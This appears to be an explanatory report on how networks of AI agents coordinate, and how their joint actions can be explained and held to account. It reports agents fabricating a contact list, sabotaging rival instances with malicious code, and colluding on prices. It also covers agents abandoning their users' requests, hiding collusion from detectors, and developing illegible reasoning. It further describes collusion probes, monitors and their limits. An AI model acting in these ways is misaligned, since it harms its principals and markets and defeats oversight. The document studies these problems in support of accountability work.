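# Interpretability, coordination and accountability in networks of AI agents

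## Networks of AI agents and the properties they can share

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and observes the result. A network of AI agents is two or more agents whose outputs or effects become inputs to one another. Companies already use these networks to research questions and write software, and the first services that let agents pay for goods are in operation. Because several agents, and sometimes several companies, contribute to what a network does, the people affected can find it hard to learn why an outcome came about, object to it, or establish who should be held responsible.

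### Agents and how they connect

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", which excludes a model that answers one question and stops. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, add that an agent needs a harness, which is software around the model that turns its text into actions and feeds the outcomes back in. They also caution that verbs like "plan" and "negotiate" describe a pattern of output that would count as planning or negotiating if a human produced it, and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

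Each agent discussed below works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A link between two agents is any channel through which one can affect the other, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. Two agents can therefore form a network without anyone planning it, as the scheduling assistants of two employees do when the employees use the same calendar.

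One common arrangement has an orchestrator directing a set of workers. In the research tool that Anthropic describes, a lead agent plans how to answer the user's query and starts subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). This set-up beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, though such systems use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Early problems came from vague instructions. When the lead agent wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The subagents could not coordinate with each other, so only better instructions from the lead agent could prevent the overlap.

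Orchestrators can also direct other orchestrators. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani describes a parent agent that briefs two "feature leads", each of which starts two or three specialists. The parent never sees how the leads split the work, which keeps its context uncluttered but also means it cannot give a full account of what the agents below it did.

Agents can also work as peers in a shared workspace, without a lead agent. Osmani says they then need a common task list, direct messages, and file locks that stop two agents from editing the same thing at once. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 of Anthropic's Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux operating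 system. According to slides from UT Austin, all 16 agents at first had the same job, making Linux boot, and all hit the same bug. Their fixes overlapped and conflicted. They made progress again only after a change to the harness, which had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files and gave each agent a different set of remaining files to get right.

A shared workspace can mislead the agents that use it. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and common file storage. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another, a Claude Sonnet model, to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with the list's name on it. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed,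 and the four agents searched for the list for four days while humans kept telling them it did not exist. A message board can also serve as the workspace, as one did for about 1,200 agents in July 2026.

In a market, agents with different owners meet, and each pursues its own owner's interest. So far researchers have studied this mostly in simulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers an open-source environment in which consumers' agents and businesses' agents find each other, talk and transact. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs 100 agents for 30 simulated days in a second-hand market, where each has an inventory, something it wants to buy, a maximum price it will pay and a minimum price it will accept for its own goods. The simulated platform records the agents' messages and actions, who owns which items and in what condition, and who has promised what to whom, so the researchers can link a failure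 to the transactions it affected. A participant in a real market sees only its own agent's side of the deal and whatever the platform's operator discloses.

### What an organisation loses at each boundary

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum of common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction, which gives them three tiers.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, controls the medium through which they communicate, and has the authority to fix what goes wrong. In one example, a company chatbot passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent in plain text. The request leaves out the departure airport, the booking agent guesses, and the company ends up with a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The company can fix this with a form that blocks the booking until every field is filled, and it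 can introduce the form immediately, without asking anyone. A company can also leave this tier without noticing, because once a customer sends their own agent into its service chat, the system contains an agent the company does not control.

Federated governance covers several organisations that deploy agents under agreed rules, whether they negotiated those rules among themselves or a platform set them. Each organisation gives up oversight and control of the whole network. It cannot inspect how another firm configured its agent, and by default each firm keeps its logs to itself. It also loses the power to undo its agent's actions. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes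 the deal above the new limit. Inside one firm, somebody would cancel the order. Here the seller already has a commitment, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which works at human speed.

Open environments have no governing body, so an organisation operating in one has no common rules and no one to enforce them. No one has the authority to issue identities to all agents, vouch for an unfamiliar agent, or order a shutdown. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An organisation can still restrict what its own agent can do, or join others in voluntary standards. Beyond that, Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile.

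An agent's tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy it, not on its capability. There is less evidence for each successive tier. For single firms there are working products and documented failures, whereas Reid and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dangers they discuss for open environments, such as agents capturing the infrastructure they depend on, have not yet appeared at scale.

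### Four properties and three ways to have them

Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out why a system did what it did. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) relate it to a human's ability to understand the cause of a decision, while *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes it in terms of behaviour that is comprehensible and meaningful to the people concerned. The first criterion is stricter, because an explanation can make sense to its reader even when it gives the wrong cause.

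Coordination means that agents' choices depend on one another and together produce an outcome. The outcome need not be good, and nobody needs to have intended it.

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) notes, however, that the disciplines that use the word do not share a single definition, and that research on multi-agent systems often leaves it undefined.

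Contestability is the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed. A complaints address that nobody reads does not provide it.

Saying that a network "is interpretable", or has a similar property, can mean that every member has the property, that it holds between the members, or that the network as a whole has it. For interpretability, one of these can be true while another is false.

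Suppose that three firms' agents handle a delivery, and that each agent is interpretable, meaning that its owner can understand why it acted as it did. But one agent uses "deadline" for the day the goods leave and the next uses it for the day they arrive, so the agents misread each other. The goods come late, and nobody can explain why because nobody has all three logs.

Suppose two agents have worked together for weeks and have slipped into a compressed shorthand, a drift that Reid and colleagues count among the risks of open environments. Each agent can reliably work out what the other is doing and why, so they are interpretable to each other if we replace people with agents in the definition. But a human auditor can't understand either agent's notes or what the pair has done.

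Finally, the behaviour of a network can be easy to understand even when its agents are opaque to their owners and to one another. If an insurer cuts its price and thousands of such shopping agents from different makers switch to it, an analyst who has only the price list and the sales figures can explain that the cheaper offer drew the buyers.

Real networks can also differ from their members in other properties. Carlini's 16 agents could all write code, but as a team they got stuck on a single bug. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that each pass their own safety tests can still fail in combination. A company that has only examined its agents one by one therefore has very little evidence about the network.

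### An order for 10 lots

In a fictional case, firm A needs 1,000 parts. A lot is 100 parts, so A's buying agent orders "10 lots" through firm B. B's coordinating agent, whose job is to place such orders with suppliers, reads a lot as 1,000 parts and orders 10,000 from firm C. C's supplier agent receives a valid order and accepts it. An invoice for 10,000 parts goes to firm D, which handles the payment. D's payment agent finds that the invoice matches the order and pays it.

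Each step looks reasonable on its own. A's agent ordered the right amount in an ordinary unit. B's agent passed on what it took the order to mean, and C's agent had no reason to turn down a large sale. D's agent ran the check that is supposed to catch mistakes, but both documents it compared were written after the misreading, so the match showed only that C had billed what B ordered. The agents also coordinated in the sense above, since each choice depended on the one before, but together they delivered ten times what A wanted.

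A better form might not have helped, because an order with the fields "quantity: 10" and "unit: lot" is complete and valid but can still be read both ways. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, the use of the same word with different meanings on either side of a boundary. They describe the resulting failure as silent because each agent acts on its own interpretation. Their remedy is an agreement between the firms that defines the key terms, so the case belongs in the federated tier. If A's agent had found B's on the open web, the firms might have no such agreement.

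The story is a little ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connect agents to one another outside software development. Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Payment has moved faster, and since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases through Mastercard. Every link in the chain therefore has some counterpart in use or in development, though a purchase with an agent at all four points is still unusual.

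When 10,000 parts arrive at A's warehouse, the people involved face these questions:

- What happened? The four firms hold four separate logs, and in each of them the transaction looks like a success.
- Who made the difference? B's agent misread the unit. But A's agent could have written "1,000 parts", and a question from C's agent about the size of the order might have brought the error to light.
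- Who must answer for it, and to whom? A dealt only with B, and may never have heard of D.
- Who can object, and would an objection still change anything once the parts have shipped and the money has gone?
- Who pays for the 9,000 parts that nobody wanted?

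## Coordination: how agents come to act together

To find out who caused an outcome such as the mistaken order for 10,000 parts, an investigator must first know how the agents' choices came to depend on one another. This can happen in at least four ways: an orchestrator assigns the work, agents agree by message, they follow a convention, or they react to traces others have left in a shared environment.

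### Coordination, cooperation, collusion and similarity

Suppose the agents of two rival shops both raise the price of umbrellas by 10%. A customer who sees only the prices can't tell why. If both agents reacted to the same rain forecast, and each would have raised its price whatever the other did, their actions are similar but not coordinated. If one agent watches the other's price and follows it, they coordinate. Cooperation is coordination that serves a shared goal or each other's goals, as when a shop that has sold out sends customers to its rival. Collusion is cooperation at an outsider's expense between parties who are supposed to compete with or check each other, such as an agreement between the two agents to raise the price together.

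Agents can also coordinate without cooperating, as enemies do when each responds to the other's moves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing each other's processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

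Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended. In some, one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one gave up, or all agreed to a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents often made peace by leaving notes in the shared code that explained their instructions, apologised and asked for a human. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a speed contest between their programming languages, and the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral while favouring Rust. The losers conceded, abandoning what their own users had asked for, so cooperation among agents does not guarantee that they are still serving their principals.

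### Assignment by an orchestrator

Workers under an orchestrator do not need to know about one another. Their choices still depend on one another, because the orchestrator considers the rest of the work when it writes each brief and may send out new briefs after seeing the first results.

The briefs show what each worker was supposed to do, so an auditor can compare that with what it did. They reveal less about why the orchestrator divided the work that way. In the parts case, B's agent sent C a clear order for 10,000 parts, and nothing in the order showed that it was based on a misreading.

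Telling agents that one of them is in charge may not change much. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the types of team, and a third made one agent CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were all bad.

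The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged and how much they worked on files that others had written. The share merged fell as swarms grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, but mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. An auditor who looked only at merge rates could easily mistake agents avoiding each other for teamwork.

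### Agreement by message

When agents agree by message, one makes a proposal, another accepts or amends it, and each then acts expecting the other to keep to it. Agents can also use messages to pool information. *PACE* (2026), a study of what teams of language models gain from working together, states formally that communication cannot add information about the answer when every agent holds the same evidence, and that it can, but may not, when the evidence is divided. Anthropic's own groups often failed to pool facts that their members held separately. Even agents with identical evidence may need messages to settle who does what.

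Anthropic also tested agents that had a reason not to agree. Three to eight agents sold goods in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. Each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so undercutting drives the price down to cost. When given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

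A regulator with the log of that channel could read the agreement in plain words. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, leaving no agreement to read. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone would not prove it. Competing sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price, and copies of one model may pick the same number without coordinating. A regulator would want to know whether prices stayed well above cost and whether the other sellers followed when one changed its price.

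### Convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of convention in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone prefers to follow it provided the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. Driving on the left is an example.

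Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reproduce a game with this structure from an experiment on language models. Two players each choose F or J without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff shown:

| | Other player chooses F | Other player chooses J |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses F** | 100 | −50 |
| **Player chooses J** | −50 | 100 |

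If a player thinks the other will choose F with probability *p*, then choosing F is worth an average of 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 50. Choosing J is worth 100 − 150*p*, so F is better when *p* is above one half. At one half, both options are worth 25, while two players who reliably match get 100 each. The payoffs give no reason to prefer F to J, so each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. One success with F can raise the expectation that the other player will choose it again, and the next success confirms it.

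Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random from a larger population and showed each its own past results. Whole populations settled on one option, although the agents had no information that they belonged to a population. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this agreement was spontaneous. The software made each agent keep the last option that had worked, which favours repetition, and the models may have learned from published research how such games go. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a success as the best move.

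In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that all the models they questioned assumed the game had only two players. If every pair had stuck to its first success, the population would have stayed split among different options. They also found that a small committed minority could overturn an established convention. This last result matters most here because, wherever the models learned to play, their choices changed when other agents' choices did, which is enough for coordination.

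Agents that have never met may have no convention to rely on, and may fail to notice. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they have not agreed what the light means, Bob's guess is worth 0 on average, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5. Yet Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for a cat, GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and each described its own reading as the natural or usual one. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The models removed the wall consistently when their prompts included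 a shared set of written principles for coordination.

Conventions are hard to audit because the log records the signal but not its meaning. An auditor who reads "light on" or "10 lots" has to infer what each agent took the signal to mean from how that agent behaved over many cases.

### Traces left in a shared environment

Termites build nests without giving each other instructions, because each responds to what others have already built. Biologists call this coordination through traces left in a common environment stigmergy. Software agents can do the same with any file or data store that several of them can edit. In July 2026, agents used a shared software cache as a message board.

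In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do this without knowing that anyone else was there. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a store for intermediate results, which the prompt described as an aid to the agent's own work. Two of them held halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Each looked in the store, found it empty and saved its own result. Each then looked again, read the other's entry and submitted the right answer.

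With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two agents sharing a store both got the answer right in 49 of 50 runs. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and left the prompts unchanged, none of the 50 runs succeeded. A colleague who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol got 47 successes with the shared store and none with private stores. The agents clearly needed the shared store to coordinate, but they also needed a sentence in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the experiment, because the agents no longer checked the store after their partner had written to it.

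Models also differed in whether they saved results that other agents could find. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saved no half-result in 100 runs of the original experiment, but it solved the problem in all 50 runs where the researchers had put the missing values in the store beforehand. A model that fails to coordinate in one test may therefore coordinate easily once another agent leaves useful traces.

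The agents showed little sign of writing for a reader. GPT-6 Astra saved its results just as often when nobody else could see them. Agents can also read each other's entries without coordinating. In one set of 50 runs, GPT-5 nano agents appeared to coordinate in 17, but mostly because they had chosen the same name for an entry, such as "calc", and read back a value that another agent had written over theirs. When the researchers counted only entries that the reading agent had never written, 2 runs remained. Agents could not see who had written an entry in the store. If a log also lacked this information, an agent reading another's work would appear to be reading its own notes. Abrahamsson and colleagues advise operators to log who wrote each entry and to give agents separate stores when they have no reason to share one.

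### Copies that act alike

In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents built on one model at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The same model given the same task at the same moment is likely to produce the same name, so the agents did not need to agree on one. Such similarity can do as much damage as deliberate coordination. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

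The case is harder if an agent knows that it is dealing with a copy, because it could then predict the copy's choice by considering its own, an idea known as superrationality. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication, after telling them that the other players ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 as a benchmark for uncoordinated play. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models scored above 0 when the game rewarded matching choices, but below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently.

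An agent's success at matching its partner's choices is weak evidence that it has reasoned about its partner, because two copies with the same habits will match anyway. Games that reward agents for choosing differently are a better test, because shared habits make that harder.

### Measuring dependence

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is what remains once *X* is known. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If two copies of a model both pick A or B according to the same public coin toss, each choice completely determines what the other must be, so their mutual information is one bit even though neither copy affected the other. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) acknowledges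 that the measure cannot by itself distinguish direct interaction from a common input or an effect of the prompt.

Synergy is information that several sources give only in combination. Suppose two agents each output 0 or 1, and a job succeeds only if their outputs differ:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Failure |
| 0 | 1 | Success |
| 1 | 0 | Success |
| 1 | 1 | Failure |

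If all four rows are equally likely, knowing one agent's output leaves the chance of success at one half, so that output alone carries zero bits of information about the result. The two outputs together determine the result and carry one bit, all of it synergistic. In general, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, the information that two sources carry about a result is the sum of four parts: what each provides on its own (redundancy), what only the first provides, what only the second provides, and what only the two together provide (synergy). Perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information.

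Synergy shows that the result depends on the combination of the two agents' outputs, but it too fails to show that either agent adjusted to the other. The table would look the same if they had tossed coins in separate rooms. To show that one did adjust, a researcher has to break the connection between the agents and see what changes, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did with private stores.

### A guessing game without messages

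*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not see the other guesses or the size of the group. Agents that all react alike do badly at this task. For example, if the target is 250 and all ten guess 30, the total of 300 is too high, and if all then drop to 20, the total of 200 is too low.

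Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One gave only the rules, another added a persona for each agent, and a third added personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of his tests asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ;*V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ;*V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V* is the group's error and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for the agent's equal share of the target. A positive score indicates synergy. As controls, Riedl recalculated his measures on scrambled data. One kind of scrambling mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the other agents' patterns.

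He found synergy under all three prompts, but only when he pooled the groups. Tested individually, about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. The differences between the prompts are more informative. Under the third prompt, the combined guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error, whereas under the other two they barely helped. The agents there also kept more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. Even so, success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). Three other large models gave broadly similar results on the same task, the only one tested, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to break out of the swings.

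In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had other models play the same game and compared the results with earlier data on people. They did not repeat Riedl's synergy tests. When players learned the size of the error, groups of models corrected for about 139% of it on average, and human groups for about 77%. In the larger human groups, 19% of players kept one number for an entire game and left the adjusting to others, which no model did. Some models solved certain versions as fast as people, but they improved little from game to game. These results fit Riedl's finding that stable roles are weaker when the prompt does nothing to encourage them.

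### Training models to work with other agents

Developers have begun to train models directly for coordination. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown attributed the improvement mainly to more general and powerful models and did not say what else had changed.

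It is unclear how much adding more agents helps. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a famous mathematical problem, but Brown had no evidence that so many were needed and gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gained most when going from one agent to ten, and that groups of 10 or 30 caught up with a group of 100 when given more time. By contrast, a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, which Understanding AI also notes, found that teams beat single agents on some tasks even when the single agents had plenty of time.

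An auditor may also need to examine how the agents were trained. The agents in July 2026 organised themselves into teams without being prompted to, and Brown's account suggests they had learned to do so beforehand. The prompts and messages of such a group can show what the agents did together, but the reason they tried to work together may lie in training records that only the developer holds.

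## Interpretability: explaining what a group of agents did

An explanation of joint action should cover what the agents agreed, what information each agent had, and why this outcome occurred rather than another. In the parts case, the agents of firms A and B agreed on "10 lots" without agreeing how many parts were in a lot. Only A's agent had the information that A needed 1,000 parts. A's staff want to know why 10,000 parts arrived rather than 1,000. C's staff may ask why nobody checked such a large quantity before the order went through, and that question needs a different answer.

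Zhu and colleagues use "explainability" to mean techniques that make a system's workings understandable. Many of these, such as SHAP, treat a model as a black box and estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Researchers developed them mainly for models that make one prediction at a time, and Zhu and colleagues find them limited for agents, whose decisions build on earlier decisions. Applied to B's agent, such a technique might reveal that the word "lots" led it to order 10,000 parts, but not that A's agent had used the word for something else.

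### What an investigator can read

An investigator has up to four kinds of material to work with. In the parts case, they might offer the following:

| Material | What it could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A's order for "10 lots" and B's order for 10,000 parts | What each agent took a lot to be |
| Written reasoning | A line in which B's agent converts lots into parts | Any assumption the agent never wrote down |
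| Internal activations | Signs that B's agent was unsure of the unit, if someone had trained a classifier to detect them | Why it settled on 1,000 parts per lot |
| Statistics of the whole group | That orders in lots often come out ten times too large when they pass through B | Why this particular order went wrong |

Messages are the easiest to read, and sometimes they contain the whole agreement, as they did when Anthropic's pricing agents settled on minimum prices. But agents may leave the important part unsaid. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran 1,000 simulated committee discussions in which some members had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the option the evidence did not support. In 57% of these discussions, no colluding agent argued for that option in public before the vote. They also built a detector that used every member's public position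 in every round. When they set it to flag only 1% of honest discussions, it caught 5% of the attempts to steer the vote. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary-looking text, so an innocent-looking transcript does not rule out secret coordination.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Reid and colleagues consider monitoring this reasoning the best tool now available for detecting deception, but they warn that training for greater capability can make it less readable. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which discusses illegible reasoning that appeared after optimisation for performance. Even readable reasoning may omit what drove the decision, and it covers only what the agent that wrote it could see.

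Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns associated with lying, for example. This requires access to the activations, which a company that rents a model from its developer normally lacks.

Group statistics include the measures of synergy described above and surveys of what a population of agents leaves behind. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses an AI system called the AI Anthropologist to sort the artefacts that agents make for one another. Some only pass on information, others set out plans or assign tasks, and a few become lasting institutions that many agents use and extend. Some notes marked "CRITICAL" or "EMERGENCY" only passed on information, so the category depends on how other agents used a note as well as on its wording.

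*AI Agent Behavioral Science* argues for this kind of observation because negotiation and coordination also depend on social context and past interactions, which examining a model's internals leaves out. This is a good reason to study groups, but examining internals can still be useful, and a pattern across thousands of orders may not explain a particular order.

### Reading several agents' activations together

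In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to every agent in a group and combined the scores. They trained the probes on simulated committees and tested them on tasks not used in training, including a blackjack game in which players secretly shared a count of the cards.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining the scores reached 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack task. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

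Combining the scores is difficult because the investigator does not know how many agents are colluding. One of the methods that Mohsin and Rahman use considers every possible group of suspects *C* and calculates

*S*(*C*) = (average score of *C* − average score of the rest) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|rest|)

where |*C*| is the number of suspects and |rest| the number of other agents. The group with the highest *S* becomes the suspected coalition. Suppose five agents score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Suspecting only one of the high scorers gives about 2.0, suspecting both gives 3.3, and adding a third agent brings the value down to 2.2, so the method picks the pair. Rose and colleagues argue that probably no single statistic is best for every size of coalition and strength of signal, and none of those they tried came out best across all their models and tasks.

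Mohsin and Rahman question whether such probes detect collusion. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. They therefore added agents that received the same instruction and a note that they had decided to refuse. The probe design of Rose and colleagues did not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on examples that included refusers. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed.

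They also found that scoring a discussion after the vote makes detection look easier than it is. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option reached 0.990 without using any activations. That rule detects nothing before the vote, when a warning would be useful.

There is still some evidence that activations reflect the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction to collude and let them choose whether to follow it; 1,802 colluded and 560 refused. When the instruction was missing, a probe trained on these choices still separated agents that colluded from those that refused, with an AUROC of 0.73. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In another test, they trained the goal of colluding into the model without mentioning it in any prompt, and probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. They caution that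 the probes may have partly detected some other effect of that training.

Collusion that agents begin without being told to is probably the more important case in practice. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on other researchers' environments where this had happened, and the probes only partly worked. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the transcripts would not have helped much either.

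An investigator with a perfect probe could identify which agents were colluding, but not what they had agreed or why. The probe would detect nothing in the parts case, because no agent was hiding anything.

### From interpretable agents to an interpretable network

Companies could avoid much of this trouble if making each agent interpretable were enough to make the network interpretable. The argument that it is enough runs as follows:

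1. People can understand why each agent acted as it did.
2. The outcome results from the agents' actions and nothing else.
3. Anyone who understands every action behind an outcome understands the outcome.
4. Therefore, people can understand why the network produced the outcome.

The conclusion requires someone who understands all the agents, but the word "people" doesn't guarantee that. Each owner may understand one agent while nobody understands them all, as in the late delivery by three firms' agents.

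Outcomes also depend on more than what agents do, contrary to the argument. For instance, the agents that solved a problem through a shared store failed when researchers gave each agent a private one. A defender can fix the argument by counting the store and the surrounding software as parts of the network that people must also understand.

Understanding every agent's action may still not explain the outcome, and this problem is harder to fix because an explanation of one agent's action usually takes the other agents' actions as given. Suppose that five sellers' agents follow the same rule, which is to charge the lowest price on a public board and never be the first to cut it. The goods cost €8 and all five agents charge €12. Each owner can correctly explain that their agent charges €12 because the other four do. Together, the five explanations are circular, and none of them explains why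 the price is €12 rather than €9. Explaining that requires knowing that the sellers started at €12 and recognising that the price can never fall if everyone follows this rule.

Someone with all five rules and the price history could work this out in a minute. In small networks, that may be all anyone needs. But the argument now holds only if one person has all the explanations, their terms mean the same thing throughout, there is a record of which outputs became which inputs, and the network is small enough to follow. A company cannot ensure any of these conditions by making its own agent easier to understand.

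### Would a complete trace be enough?

One could object that this is a problem of poor records. If the network kept a complete trace of every agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, the trace would contain the explanation, and finding it would just take work.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes two properties that this objection conflates. A system is auditable if people can reconstruct what its agents did, and legible if they can understand it. A complete trace guarantees only that the system is auditable. The document recommends that developers also build interfaces that combine plan summaries, records of tool use and signs of compliance into a coherent account of each stage.

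The simplest obstacle is the number of messages. One person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read the more than 70,000 messages from July 2026 at 30 seconds each. A language model could summarise them much faster, but the investigator would have to trust that it left out nothing important.

A second difficulty is finding the few steps that mattered among the thousands that a trace lists. Careful reading alone cannot identify them, because a trace records only what happened. To say that the word "lots" made the difference, for example, is to claim that a different word would have led to a different order, which the trace cannot show.

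The logs may also lack context. Even the four firms' combined logs might not include a definition of "lot", because A's staff considered it obvious. They also would not include the developers' training records. Reid and colleagues also observe that agents routinely disclose private information while being helpful, even when told to withhold it. Pooling complete traces would share those disclosures among the firms, which gives them a reason to refuse.

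If the trace also included the training data, the models themselves and the firms' unwritten customs, an investigator could perhaps rerun the whole episode. The rerun would reproduce the mistake without explaining it, but the investigator could then change one thing and run the episode again.

### Explaining by what would have happened otherwise

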